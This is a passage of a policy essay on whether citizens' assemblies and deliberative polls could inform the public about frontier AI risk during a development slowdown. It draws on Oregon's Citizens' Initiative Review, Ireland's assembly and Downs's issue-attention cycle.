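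Minipublics mix people who disagree and give them moderators and balanced material, all of which were missing in Colorado. Robert Luskin, Gaurav Sood, James Fishkin and Kyu Hahn studied 2,601 combinations of a small group and an issue from 21 deliberative polls. They found no regular tendency for groups to become more extreme or to move towards the views of their more advantaged members. Fishkin invented deliberative polling, so he has an interest in the result, but the number of groups makes it hard to dismiss.

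The finding applies less well to citizens' assemblies. Participants in a deliberative poll give their final opinions in a confidential questionnaire, whereas members of an assembly have to agree on a text. *From Clicks to Consensus* notes that minipublics typically reach high rates of agreement, which could come from persuasion or from reluctance to hold up the group. A confidential survey after the public vote would help show which. At EPFL, members edited the wording together on a large screen and settled some disagreements by vote. In an exit survey, 39 of them rated the final report 10.4 out of 11 on average. They clearly liked the report, but someone can approve of a report overall while doubting several of its 20 proposals.

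### Measuring what people learn

The basic test is a quiz before and after. Scores can rise for reasons that have nothing to do with the meeting, such as news coverage or having seen the questions already, so researchers also test people who don't attend:

effect of taking part = participants' change in score − control group's change in score

If the participants' figure rises from 40% to 60% and the control group's rises from 40% to 46%, taking part added 14 percentage points. The best control group is volunteers who weren't picked, because they are as curious as the participants. EPFL had 137 such volunteers.

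In 2012, Kristin Carman and colleagues randomly assigned people either to discuss the use of medical evidence in American healthcare, in one of four kinds of deliberation, or only to read about it. The 961 people who deliberated learned more about medical evidence than the 377 who only read, so reading alone can't explain the gain. In *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale*, Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026) conclude from earlier research, including work on deliberative polls, that participants gain significant factual knowledge.

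South Korea provides the closest parallel to a slowdown. In 2017 the government paused construction of two nuclear reactors, Shin-Gori 5 and 6, for three months while a group of citizens considered whether to finish them. A commission drew 500 people from a survey of about 20,000, and 471 stayed to the end. They had about a month to study a briefing book and online lectures, then met for three days. On average, they answered 2.8 of eight factual questions correctly at first, 4.8 before the meeting and 6.0 after it.

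More than a third of the members were undecided at first. By the end, 59.5% wanted to finish the reactors, yet 53% also wanted the country to reduce its use of nuclear power in the long run. The group rejected part of what each camp wanted, which is some evidence that members weighed the experts' claims separately instead of siding with one camp. Members took the same quiz three times and there was no comparable control group, so repetition may explain part of the rise in scores. It is unlikely to explain the whole rise, because the average more than doubled.

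Most of the Korean gain came before the final meeting. Robert Goodin and Simon Niemeyer similarly found that members of an Australian citizens' jury about a road through a rainforest changed their views more while gathering information than during the formal discussion. Posting everyone the briefing without holding a meeting would probably not work as well, because people who expect to question experts in front of hundreds of others have a strong reason to read it that voters who only receive it in the post lack.

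### The two AI cases

Unlike EPFL, the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab used control groups. Its *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes 202 participants from across the United States and 52 from Colorado, with control groups of 273 and 67. The participants considered AI in workplaces, healthcare and housing, consumer rights, and the legal duties of companies that develop or use predictive systems. The lab's overview gives no knowledge scores, so it doesn't show how much anyone learned. The Colorado sample was so small that if about half of each group gave a particular answer, a difference of up to about 18 percentage points between participants and controls could easily be due to chance. For the national sample, the figure is about nine points.

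Colorado's law was about algorithms that help make decisions about people, such as whether to offer them a job or a loan, and not about loss of control. Participants could draw on their own experience of applying for jobs and loans, and experts could point to past cases of unfair treatment. Neither is possible with an AI catastrophe, so success in this deliberation would be weak evidence that a similar group could judge the danger from frontier AI.

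Legislators also replaced the law with a narrower one weeks before it was due to take effect in June 2026, and the Federal Trade Commission then suggested that federal law might override even that version, according to Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law, But the FTC Says That's Not Enough* (2026). Someone who had learned the details of the old law in October would have needed to learn new ones by summer. Part of the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) lists what doesn't count as automated decision-making technology, including calculators and spell-checkers.

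EPFL's final report describes no knowledge test for its minipublic. The members set their own agenda, heard experts and two national politicians, and cut eight groups of issues to five: the role of the state, education and access, work, telling human creations from AI output, and responsible use. In the exit survey, they reported a more favourable view of AI than when they arrived. This resembles the result of an earlier deliberative poll on using AI in public decisions, such as where to settle refugees and whether to grant parole. Stanford CDDRL reports that the poll had a control group and that participants' support for using AI rose with their knowledge.

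By contrast, the audience that Kestin and Soares surveyed at the Harvard talk became more worried. The two results are compatible because people were learning about different things. Someone can reasonably conclude both that an algorithm would help to settle refugees and that a much more capable system might escape control. Organisers who choose which part of the subject to teach may therefore also be choosing which way opinion moves.

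### Whether the learning lasts

Knowledge from a few days of study may fade, but interest in politics can last longer. In 2019 a deliberative poll called *America in One Room* brought more than 500 voters together for a weekend. About a year later, participants still differed from the control group in how they voted, which the researchers attributed to greater political engagement.

Forgetting matters less for a minipublic than for an electorate, since members only have to remember the evidence until they report. It would become a problem if a government asked the same people to review a slowdown a year later, but they would need new briefings anyway because the models would have changed.

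### Catastrophic risk

Minipublics on AI have mostly dealt with systems that people already use. Connected by Data (2024) describes a public panel that met alongside Britain's AI safety summit in 2023, as part of a programme intended to discuss AI's present effects rather than "purely existential harms". In the survey before EPFL's assembly, 63% of respondents were very or extremely concerned that AI might become too powerful or uncontrollable, and slightly fewer were as concerned about jobs. The assembly's five issues included work but not loss of control, although the members' opening statement calls for limits on AI systems' power to make decisions by themselves.

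No minipublic seems to have had a random sample of citizens spend days on whether people could lose control of advanced AI, with expert witnesses on both sides. The closest was an online exercise in 2023 in which the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked members of the public to rank the risks of AI. CIP (2023) found that participants cared more about good governance than about any specific risk, and that they wanted to avoid relying too much on technology nobody understands. Ranking risks is much less demanding than questioning experts who disagree about them.

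More recent projects have covered topics closer to frontier AI. Stanford's lab has run a deliberation on AI agents with several companies, which Stanford FSI's *People Shaping AI* calls the first industry-wide forum of its kind. In September 2026, 40 people met in Utah to discuss AI policy. The headline of KSL's *Utahns speak their minds on AI policy* (2026) quotes advice to "learn from experts, not from lobbyists".

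Eleven days after Amodei's essay, Landemore and Audrey Tang's *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026) proposed a citizens' assembly on the speed of AI development. The assembly would represent all of humanity and be independent of companies and governments. Landemore and Tang think labs and countries would mostly prefer to slow down together, but each fears a rival will race ahead. Outside evaluators could report whether everyone was keeping to the agreed pace. But the labs would bring in those evaluators and define the risk thresholds, so a rival government would have little reason to trust the evaluators' reports. Landemore and Tang therefore want a witness that all parties find credible.

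A group could be credible in this way without being competent. Its members would come from many countries, speak different languages, and face a dispute that eight weeks of debate in 2023 failed to resolve. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) sketches a hypothetical British assembly on AI with 100 people and 60 hours of work. That is about twice as long as the typical concerned participant spent on the 2023 debate, but less than the typical sceptic spent. Members with 60 hours would be no more likely than the 2023 participants to agree on the chance of catastrophe.

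Members could make better use of the time by deciding how much risk a society should bear, which Xiyue thinks assemblies are well suited to do. They could express their decision as conditions for experts to check. Organisers could then test competence directly by asking each member to explain the best argument on each side, say which facts the experts agree on, and name a finding that would change the recommendation. A member who could do all three would understand the dispute well enough to advise on it, even without knowing which side was right.

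### Letting AI run the discussion, or replace it

EPFL's members avoided using AI while they discussed it. Other organisers want to use it because assemblies are slow and expensive and typically have only 50 to 200 members. Stanford's lab already uses an online platform that does much of the moderator's job by managing a queue of speakers and prompting people who have said little. In 2021, nearly a thousand Americans used the platform to discuss climate and energy.

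AI can also draft the group's conclusions. Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind built the *Habermas Machine*, which turns members' written opinions into a joint statement and revises it after they criticise the draft. In a study published in 2024, people preferred its statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time. This suggests that it can find acceptable wording, but people can agree on a statement without understanding the subject any better. Enríquez and colleagues also warn that AI summaries often underrepresent minority views. On catastrophic risk, that minority might be the few members who had noticed a flaw in the argument that the risk is low.

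Chwalisz and colleagues distinguish tools that strengthen people's abilities from tools that do the work for them. An AI system that turns a dense briefing into a podcast, or sorts members' questions for the experts, leaves members to judge the evidence, while one that weighs the competing experts and presents a conclusion does the judging for them. Some practitioners told the researchers that giving a group an AI summary of its own discussion puts a "layer of plastic wrap" between people and what they produced.

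The furthest step is to have AI agents deliberate in people's place. *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026) began by testing this with simulated people. In 1,000 discussions about how to govern swarms of AI agents, the participants agreed so readily that every discussion ended at the earliest possible round. Real people disagree more than this, even about much less important questions. The agents then had to divide a fixed budget between AI safety priorities. In almost 6,000 of these discussions, agents instructed to write longer messages or cooperate less had more influence, and Claude had more influence than the four other models. Sanders's complaint about human groups therefore applies to artificial ones too, except that the advantage comes from an agent's instructions and model.

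The researchers also had 746 real people try three ways of setting such a budget. People either joined a discussion with four AI agents, were interviewed by an agent that then spoke for them, or were interviewed by a single AI system that wrote the policy alone. Most preferred to take part themselves, though they liked having an agent speak for them more than having one system write the policy. They also changed their views more when they took part. The study didn't test whether they had learned more, but people who send a substitute miss the chance to hear an objection and answer it.

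In other research, people discussed questions from earlier deliberative polls with a chatbot, and their opinions tended to move in the same direction as the original participants' had. This would be a cheap way to give many more people part of the experience, though a shift in opinion doesn't measure knowledge either.

Anthis and colleagues see a special use for agents on subjects where companies and governments hold information they can't readily share. An agent could perhaps read a lab's confidential test results on a citizen's behalf. The citizen would then have to trust the agent's reading, and the company that built the agent might also have run the tests.

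## Getting a minipublic's findings to everyone else

The 40 people who met in Lausanne may now understand AI policy much better, but almost everyone else in Switzerland knows no more than before. A minipublic can influence a country's decisions by advising the government directly, which doesn't require anyone else to learn anything, or by reporting to voters, who treat it as a trusted intermediary and use its findings to make up their own minds. Advice to government might improve a decision without changing public opinion, so a supporter of a slowdown who wants an informed electorate needs voters to trust and use the findings.

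### Oregon's one-page statement

Oregon has the best-studied example. Its voters decide on proposed laws, known as ballot measures, at general elections. From 2010, the state's Citizens' Initiative Review gathered panels of 20 to 24 registered voters, chosen by lot to match the electorate. Each panel studied one measure for several days.

In *Empowering Citizen Deliberation in Direct Democratic Elections*, Knobloch, Gastil and colleagues describe the 2012 schedule. Panelists spent Monday learning how the process worked. They heard supporters and opponents of the measure on Tuesday and questioned witnesses of their choice on Wednesday. On Thursday they heard closing arguments and began drafting, and by Friday they had finished a one-page statement. The state printed this statement in the official Voters' Pamphlet, which it mails to every registered voter and which 80% of voters say they use.

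The page set out findings of fact, the best arguments on each side and how many panelists took each position, so it could convey more than an endorsement does. On the 2012 panel on private casinos, 17 of 24 members opposed them, but the panel's first finding was that economists disagreed about the long-term economic impact. A panel on frontier AI could tell voters that experts disagree about the chance of catastrophe and still recommend licensing.

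### What reading it changed

The first panel, in August 2010, studied Measure 73, which proposed longer minimum sentences for repeated sex crimes and jail for repeated drunk driving. About 70% of Oregonians supported it, but the panel opposed it by 21 to 3. Its findings, which the Citizens' Initiative Review (2021) has republished, included the unintended consequence that 15-year-olds could face a mandatory 25-year sentence.

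*Beyond Endorsements and Partisan Cues* (Gastil 2014) reports an experiment with 431 Oregonians who hadn't yet voted or read the pamphlet. One group read nothing, the second read a bland letter about the pamphlet, the third read the official summary, and the fourth read the panel's page. About two-thirds of each of the first three groups planned to vote yes, compared with only 40.5% of the fourth. The page had the most effect on people who had been undecided in August. Of those who read it, 78% ended up opposed, compared with about half of those in the other groups.

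Measure 73 still passed, with 57% of the vote. If two-thirds of non-readers and 40% of readers vote yes, about 63% of voters would have to read the page for the measure to fail, and far fewer did.

Gastil, Ársælsson and colleagues (2023) tested whether readers also learned anything. In *Deliberative panels as a source of public knowledge*, they pooled experiments on 13 reviews in five states, in which 10,872 voters judged whether claims about the measures were true or false. Without the panel's page, voters got 44% right. Gastil and colleagues put readers' score at about 60% in one place, but elsewhere they give a gain of about 10 percentage points, which fits better with their small average effect (0.18 standard deviations). In a narrower comparison, readers of the panel's page got 50% right and readers of the official guide got 44%. Democrats and Republicans gained about equally.

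The page helped readers with only some facts. Of the 69 claims with enough answers to test, they did significantly better on 33 and significantly worse on three, though the three worse results could be chance. In a 2012 experiment on a tax measure, readers answered only about four of ten questions correctly, though that was twice as many as people who had read nothing.

Many people changed their vote on the sentencing measure, but it was the only one of the 13 where readers' knowledge did not improve on average. (An earlier article, *Assessing the Electoral Impact of the 2010 Oregon Citizens' Initiative Review*, did report an effect on knowledge.) Many readers may have followed the panel, or found its arguments about values persuasive. In a survey experiment published in 2018, Sean Ingham and Ines Levin found that people's opinions moved towards a minipublic's conclusions after they learned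 of those conclusions. So people defer to minipublics to some extent, and a change in votes is poor evidence that voters have learned the facts.

### How many voters used it

Estimates of readership come from small telephone surveys. Slides titled *The Citizens' Initiative Review* give the share of voters who had read at least one statement as 29% in 2010, 43% in 2012 and 44% in 2014. The 2010 figure comes from 68 people, and response rates ranged from 3% to 9%. Knobloch and colleagues report that 53% read the casino statement in 2012, which contradicts the slides' 43% for at least one statement. People who agree to take an election survey are probably also more likely to read voter pamphlets, so all these figures may be too high.

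Awareness stopped growing after the second round of panels. According to the Scholars Strategy Network, from 2012 to 2016 between 51% and 54% of the electorate knew about the review. A free page, mailed to every voter just before they needed it, reached about two in five. A panel on federal AI policy would struggle to reach as large a share, because the United States has no national ballot measures and no national voter pamphlet to carry its findings.

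### Ireland's assembly and the abortion referendum

Ireland used a minipublic both to advise politicians and to inform voters. In 2016 the government set up a Citizens' Assembly of 99 members, with abortion as its main subject. The assembly voted 64% to 36% to allow abortion without restrictions in early pregnancy, the Gazette reported. A parliamentary committee then took up the recommendations, and in May 2018 voters removed the constitutional ban in a referendum, with 66% in favor.

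McShane's *Thirty-sixth Amendment to the Constitution Exit Poll* (2018) found that 66% of the 1,264 voters asked had heard of the assembly. Of those, 70% knew that its members were randomly selected citizens, so a little under half of all voters knew what made it different from an ordinary committee. People who had heard of it rated their trust in it at 6.5 out of 10 on average, while voters as a whole rated their trust in most politicians at 4.2.

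Elkink, Farrell and colleagues (2020), in *The Death of Conservative Ireland?*, used the same poll to test whether knowing about the assembly was linked to how people voted. They compared voters of similar age, religion, party and attitude to abortion. Each extra correct answer to three questions about the assembly was associated with about 40% higher odds of voting yes, equivalent to a 59% chance instead of 50%. Trust in the assembly made no difference.

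This is weaker evidence than the Oregon experiments, because voters weren't randomly assigned to learn about the assembly. People who follow the news closely may have been more likely to know about it and to vote yes. Elkink and colleagues couldn't adjust for general political knowledge, because the pollsters had put those questions to different voters. Church attendance and age also mattered far more than knowing about the assembly, and 76% of voters said they hadn't changed their minds about abortion in five years. The assembly's larger effect may have been on politicians, who had avoided the subject for decades. Even that doesn't guarantee a win at the polls, since citizens' assemblies in British Columbia and Ontario also led to referendums and both proposals failed.

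### Lafont's objection

The philosopher Cristina Lafont thinks that adopting a minipublic's conclusions is a poor substitute for making up one's own mind. People trust its members because they are ordinary citizens. But the members change their opinions as they study, so by the end they may no longer think like the people they resemble. Some citizens will disagree with the result, and they can't vote the members out. Lafont calls accepting the conclusion anyway *blind deference*, and argues that people who do so no longer govern themselves. In *Against Anti-Democratic Shortcuts*, she prefers that minipublics stimulate public debate rather than make binding decisions.

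Warren and Gastil, in *Can Deliberative Minipublics Address the Cognitive Challenges of Democratic Citizenship?*, made a case for such trust in 2015, before Lafont published her objection. They argued that even the most attentive citizens don't know enough to judge most public decisions, so they have to trust somebody, and a group of people like themselves, with no career or fortune at stake, is a reasonable choice. Other defenders reply to Lafont that the members' change of mind is useful because it indicates what everyone else might think after the same study. People do seem to trust minipublics for the reason Lafont supposes. *Democracy without Shortcuts*, a summary of the debate over her book of that name, cites supporting research by James Pow, Lisa van Dijk and Sofie Marien.

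A panel's resemblance to the public is a weak reason for a reader to trust it if the reader's values differ from its members'. Someone who would accept only a 0.1% chance of catastrophe shouldn't adopt the recommendation of a panel whose members mostly accept 5%, however carefully they studied the risk. A page that gives the panel's reasons and the minority's case lets that reader notice the difference, whereas a bare recommendation doesn't. Oregon's statement therefore answers much of Lafont's objection, but only for people who read the reasons. The 2010 experiment suggests that some readers changed their vote without learning more facts.

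### Whether a minipublic is a credible adviser

Of the conditions that make a speaker worth believing, a minipublic best meets those of sharing its audience's interests and having its claims checked. Its members have no product to sell, and in Oregon advocates for both sides could comment on the drafts. Knobloch and colleagues found that every factual finding in the 2012 statements rested on evidence the panels had heard or on the text of the measure. Members also put in a week of effort. But they face almost no penalty for a mistake, because they never stand for re-election.

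The main weakness of minipublics is their limited knowledge. Suppose a panel has a 50% chance of knowing which AI policy is better for a voter and a 90% chance of sharing that voter's interests, while a lab's chief executive has a 90% chance of knowing and a 60% chance of sharing the voter's interests. By Lupia and McCubbins's reasoning, the panel's advice is right 70% of the time and the executive's 59%. But if the question is so hard that the panel's chance of knowing falls to 10%, its advice is right only 54% of the time. A minipublic is therefore a better guide to whether a company has kept its promises, or how much risk to accept, than to how likely a catastrophe is.

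### What governments did with public comments on AI

Public advice can influence policy only if the government listens. *Lost in Translation* (Aaronson and Moreno, 2025) compared three governments that had asked the public about AI. All three used open calls for comment rather than minipublics, so the respondents were self-selected.

| | United States | Colombia | Australia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Models whose weights anyone can download | A roadmap for ethical AI | Safe and responsible AI |
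| Comments | 326 | 73 | 510 |
| Time allowed | 5 weeks | 8 days | 9 weeks |
| From opening to the government's report | About 5 months | 2 weeks | 7½ months |

The American request contained 9 main questions and 52 sub-questions, and most respondents answered only a few. The agency's final report didn't show how the comments had affected it. Colombia published its final roadmap six days after comments closed and left the draft's structure and content largely unchanged. More than half of the respondents in Colombia were academics.

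Of the three governments, Australia did the most. It held roundtables and an online town hall for 345 people, then published a response that matched concerns to planned actions, including a temporary expert group to design safeguards. Aaronson and Moreno still concluded that none of the three had been responsive, meaning that none had really changed its policy because of the comments. That seems a little harsh on Australia, given the expert group.

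A random sample would fix the problem of who replies, but it wouldn't make officials act, as the members of France's climate convention found. By June 2026 American projects included the Snohomish Civic Assembly on AI and Utah's Common Ground Panels. *Toward Representative AI Governance* (Rose 2026) presents both as ways to channel public views into policy. Their organisers could ask officials to promise a public answer to each recommendation by a fixed date, with a reason for any they reject.

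### How long each route takes

The table compares the closest precedents with a slowdown of six months and one of two years.

| Route | Precedent | Time taken | Six months | Two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minipublic advises the government | South Korea's reactors, 2017 | A three-month pause | Enough for advice, but probably not for a law | Enough for advice and perhaps a law |
| Panel reports to voters | Oregon, 2012 | About three months from panel to election, plus recruitment | Enough only if a vote is already due | Enough |
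| Assembly, then parliament, then referendum | Ireland, 2016–2018 | More than a year from the assembly's vote to the referendum, plus the assembly's own work | Too short | Just enough |

These times come from places that already had a plan, a budget and a sponsor. South Korea's government had stopped building the reactors and was waiting for an answer. Oregon had a law, an organiser and a pamphlet, but 60% of its voters still hadn't heard of the first review by the time they voted. An American panel on frontier AI would start with none of these advantages.

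A six-month slowdown beginning in December 2026 would end in June 2027, with no federal general election during that time. A minipublic could advise Congress or a regulator within those six months if recruitment began at once, but few other people would hear of it. A two-year slowdown would include the November 2028 election. Organisers could recruit in early 2027, publish a first statement that summer, and hold a second panel with up-to-date evidence in August 2028. Judging by Oregon's record, perhaps half the electorate would know about the panel by the election, and fewer would have read its findings.

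In *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, Landemore proposes that AI systems first consult people around the world and, within months, draft a statement of what those people want from the technology. Online discussions between participants would then improve the draft, and national and global citizens' assemblies would revise or replace it over several years. A six-month slowdown could fit only the first stage, in which people would tell a chatbot what they already think without hearing the evidence. Even a two-year slowdown might end before the global assembly had met.

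## Judging how long public attention will last

All these timetables depend on people still caring about AI when a panel reports. Anthony Downs's issue-attention cycle gives a reason to doubt they will.

### Downs's five stages

Downs set out the cycle in *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972), an essay prompted by Americans' sudden enthusiasm for protecting the environment. He thought that most major domestic issues passed through five stages:

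1. *Pre-problem.* Conditions are already bad and some experts are alarmed, but most people haven't noticed.
2. *Alarmed discovery and euphoric enthusiasm.* Dramatic events frighten the public, and politicians promise that they can solve the problem soon.
3. *Realising the cost.* People gradually learn that a real solution would be expensive and would take away something that many of them enjoy.
4. *Gradual decline.* Some people get discouraged, some avoid a subject that frightens them, and others get bored. By then another issue has usually reached the second stage.
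5. *Post-problem.* The issue gets little attention apart from occasional revivals, but the agencies and programmes that governments created at the peak almost always survive.

AI risk spent years at the first stage. By September 2026 it seems to have reached the second, because the Hugging Face attack and warnings from inside the industry had alarmed people, and most of them wanted the government to act. In that month's Quinnipiac University Poll, 91% thought it important for the United States to establish guardrails for AI. 30% wanted companies to stop building powerful systems until somebody could evaluate their safety, and another 47% wanted them to slow down. The poll's question about independent safety standards mentioned slower development, but not what the person answering might lose as a result. The third stage would begin when people heard that a slowdown could shrink their pension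 or delay a drug they need.

### Three features of problems that fade

Downs didn't think every problem went through the cycle. Those that do usually have three features, and AI risk has two of them.

First, most people are not suffering from the problem. Downs noted that the sufferers usually make up less than 15% of the population. Loss of control fits, since it has harmed hardly anyone so far. It could one day harm everyone, but a possible disaster doesn't interrupt people's lives as a grocery bill does. Inflation lacks this feature because almost everybody pays higher prices. By October 2026 it had been Americans' most important issue for four years, according to YouGov's *Inflation hits a new high as Americans' top issue* (2026).

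Second, the arrangements that cause the problem benefit a majority or a powerful minority. AI risk also meets this condition, since AI companies, their investors and people who find chatbots useful all gain from rapid development.

The third feature is that the problem isn't exciting, or has stopped being exciting. Downs's example was the race riots of the 1960s. Americans paid attention to the causes of the riots while television showed the riots every night, but their interest fell sharply when the riots ended. AI risk doesn't have this feature yet, because events such as a swarm of agents attacking companies, or a researcher resigning with a warning about human survival, are exciting. If such events stopped, AI risk would have all three features.

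Downs expected concern about the environment to fade more slowly than concern about most issues, partly because people could see pollution, it threatened nearly everyone, and they could blame it on a few rich companies. People can also blame AI risk on a few rich companies, given how few Americans trust the leaders of AI companies. But they can't see AI risk the way they could see pollution, because the most dangerous models may be ones that nobody outside a lab has seen.

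### What tests of the cycle found

Downs based the cycle on his impressions rather than on data. *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (Peters and Hogwood, 1985) tested it using 2,071 occasions between 1933 and 1982 when the US federal government created, replaced or abolished an organisation. Almost every policy area had at least one clear peak decade. Two-thirds of the changes to environmental bodies came in the 1970s. Changes to natural resources bodies peaked twice, with 26% in the 1930s and 29% in the 1970s, compared with 8% in the 1950s, so an issue can return after decades of neglect.

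Downs also claimed that problems get more attention after a peak than they did before it. In the five areas where they could compare, Peters and Hogwood found that activity was on average 66% higher after the peak decade than before it. They then looked at 79 Gallup polls that asked Americans to name the country's most important problem. In seven of twelve areas, organisational change peaked in the same decade as public concern. In four others, including the environment, it peaked a decade later.

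This is fairly good news for supporters of a slowdown, because officials can keep building institutions after most voters have lost interest. But counts by decade are too coarse to show whether interest in AI will last six months or three years, and the creation of new agencies isn't evidence that voters learned anything.

Downs's example of a lasting institution was the Office of Economic Opportunity, which ran much of the War on Poverty and still existed when he wrote. Congress replaced it less than three years later, although some of its programmes, such as Head Start for young children, continue today. Such replacements are common. In commerce, 38% of the changes in the 1930s and 76% of those in the 1940s replaced one body with another. An AI regulator that Congress set up in a hurry would probably be reorganised too, when fewer voters were watching.

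Public concern about the environment didn't fade as quickly as Downs's cycle might suggest. Resources' *Environment an enduring concern* reports that the share of Americans who considered air pollution a "very serious" problem rose from 34% in 1973 to 66% in 1976, and the share for water pollution rose from 40% to 67%. Worry can therefore grow after the first burst of enthusiasm, but the figures don't refute Downs, because these people may still have thought other problems more urgent.

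In *Has the latest climate change issue-attention cycle peaked?*, Hulme (2022) identifies four waves of media attention to climate change, in 1989–91, 2006–09, 2015–16 and 2019–21. The last three accompanied major United Nations climate conferences. Sky News launched a daily climate show before the 2021 conference in Glasgow and moved it from 8.30pm to 3.30pm about a year later. Each wave lasted between one and three years, long enough to cover a short slowdown. The longest gap was about fifteen years, so a government that missed one wave couldn't count on another arriving in time.

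Some issues lead to lasting government action instead of following the issue-attention cycle. The political scientists Rogan Kersh and James Morone give tobacco and vaccines as examples, according to a blog post for a university course, *A linear approach to issue attention* (2013). The triggers they list include research that establishes a danger, anger at an industry, pressure from interest groups and finally a mass movement. AI already has the interest groups and much of the anger. The research is harder to compare, because nobody can count AI catastrophes the way doctors could count smokers with lung cancer.

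It is also unclear why attention rises and falls. Nisbet (2006), who examined 25 years of news coverage, noted that researchers had often observed these waves but rarely tested their causes. Possible causes include lobbying of journalists, journalists' need for a story, and competition from other news. The cycle therefore warns that interest may fade, but it can't be used to predict when.

### AI risk at the end of 2025

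A year before these events, AI risk had received plenty of publicity without becoming a public priority. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues found in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) that Google searches for "AI extinction" had stayed extremely low since 2023, through an open letter calling for a pause, a statement on extinction risk from leading researchers, and an international summit at Bletchley Park. Searches for "AI regulation" were also near zero until late August 2025, when they rose after news reports that a teenager, Adam Raine, had killed himself after long conversations with a chatbot.

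Search data are only a rough guide, as Trippenbach and colleagues accept, because people can worry about extinction without searching for the word. But survey results were similar. In June 2025 the Seismic Foundation, where two of the researchers work, surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries. Respondents ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment as a problem. In various polls, though, around 60% of people said they were concerned about losing control of AI.

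In October 2025 the researchers tested which messages would make Americans most likely to act, for instance by signing a petition. They wrote three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. Each of 1,063 people answered 15 questions, picking the most and least compelling of four messages each time. Jobs scored highest and children also did well. Existential risk came last overall and was last or second-last for most groups, though people aged 18 to 24 ranked it fourth.

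The researchers offer three explanations: people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and engage less with dangers unlike anything in their own lives. They acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence that these tendencies apply to AI.

The test has limits. It compared messages with each other, so existential risk could finish last and still move some people to act. Three messages are also few for such a broad theme. In the mental health theme, one odd message about an AI therapist lowered the average, which would otherwise have been zero, meaning that people chose the theme's messages as best and worst about equally often. The researchers also want to mobilise the public, so they measured what would prompt people to act, and someone could learn a fact from a message without being persuaded to sign anything.

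### High concern and low salience

By autumn 2026, concern about AI was widespread. In a Quinnipiac University poll, 73% said they were concerned about human survival, and more than half of them were very concerned. In October AP reported that 64% thought AI was developing too fast, 27% about right and 8% too slowly. Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it, according to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026).

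The 73% and the 60% of a year earlier come from different questions asked in different countries, so the gap between them doesn't show that concern jumped. Answers to Quinnipiac's question about AI in daily life, which it asked twice, had changed little since March.

Concern about AI is also different from its salience, since someone can be frightened of AI and still vote on the price of food. *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) reports that the economy, healthcare and the war with Iran were voters' top priorities just before the midterm elections. On election day, about four in ten voters called the economy the country's most important issue and about three in ten chose the state of democracy, according to PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026). That leaves roughly three in ten for all other issues combined, including AI, even though some of the most dramatic AI news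 in history was less than two months old.

These percentages don't measure knowledge. A voter who is very concerned about human survival may be unable to name anything an evaluator tests for. The public's forecasts in the Forecasting Research Institute's panel barely changed, which suggests that awareness can lag behind events. Salience is probably the best guide to future learning, because busy people look up what seems urgent. If so, the polls on concern make the prospects for learning look better than they are.

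AI did matter in the midterms, but more locally, as data centres, the buildings full of computers that run AI, became an issue in several major races. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that big majorities of voters opposed building them in their own community. Pollsters also kept asking about AI after the vote. On 20–23 November, The Economist/YouGov (2026) asked 1,623 people whether AI was advancing too quickly and whether the government should regulate it more. The survey also covered cyberattacks and a recent air traffic control outage, events that could keep technology in the news without teaching people much about who controls the most advanced models.

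### How a successful slowdown could lose its audience

A slowdown is meant to prevent frightening incidents and delay the release of startling new models, but those are also the events that keep AI in the news. If the slowdown worked, people might stop paying attention and start to wonder why they had needed it.

Suppose, for illustration, that public attention to AI halves every six months once the incidents stop. The first year of a slowdown would then receive three-quarters of all the attention the public would ever give, and the second year would add only a quarter as much as the first. If attention halved every two years instead, the second year would add about 70% as much as the first. So anyone who wants a longer slowdown to help the public learn also has to explain what will keep people interested.

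However, the incidents might continue, because a rule that limits only the training of new models would not stop existing agents from causing more. A slowdown would also create news as companies challenged the rules or accused each other of cheating.

Everyday experience could also sustain public interest. *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) reports that in September 27% of American workers worried that technology could make their jobs obsolete, up seven points in a year. Companies can keep replacing workers with the AI models they already have. If job losses reached most families, AI would no longer have the first of Downs's three features.

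But people who follow AI because of their jobs will mostly learn about jobs. A truck driver in Minnesota told AP that his main concern was losing his work to self-driving trucks. He also thought of the film *Terminator*, but said, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it". This is close to the discouragement of Downs's fourth stage. Trippenbach and colleagues found something similar in focus groups, where people cared a great deal about jobs but often saw retraining as their own responsibility rather than a political question.

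Trippenbach and colleagues still think that everyday worries can lead to rules against catastrophic risk. For example, anger over suicides linked to chatbots could persuade legislators to require safety tests before release, independent audits and protection for whistleblowers, which would also help with more dangerous models. They cite the environmental movement as a precedent, because separate campaigns on air quality, wildlife and energy gradually became one cause. They accept that legislators might stop at age limits for chatbots.

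This is a plausible route to better policy, but it mostly bypasses public learning about technical AI risk. Opposition to data centres could bypass it even more directly. If enough towns refused to host them, AI companies would have less computing power, and frontier AI might slow down without the public learning how a system could escape control.

### When action reduces the demand for action

Interest can also fall because people think the government has dealt with the problem. The political scientist Christopher Wlezien described this in *The Public as Thermostat* (1995). A thermostat calls for heat when a room is colder than its setting and stops once the room is warm enough. In the same way, the public's demand for more of a policy depends on the gap between what it wants and what it has:

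demand for more = preferred level of policy − current level of policy

Wlezien tested the idea on American attitudes to government spending. When spending rose, support for further increases tended to fall. This was clearest for defence, where many Americans wanted to spend more around 1980, but far fewer did once Reagan's military build-up was under way.

Suppose we could measure the strictness of AI rules from 0 to 10. If the public wants 7 and has 1, demand for stricter rules is the difference, 6. A licensing law that raises the level to 5 would cut demand to 2, though nobody had become less worried. A serious incident might then raise the preferred level to 9 and demand to 4. If the law went further than people wanted, demand would turn negative, and politicians could win votes by promising to relax it.

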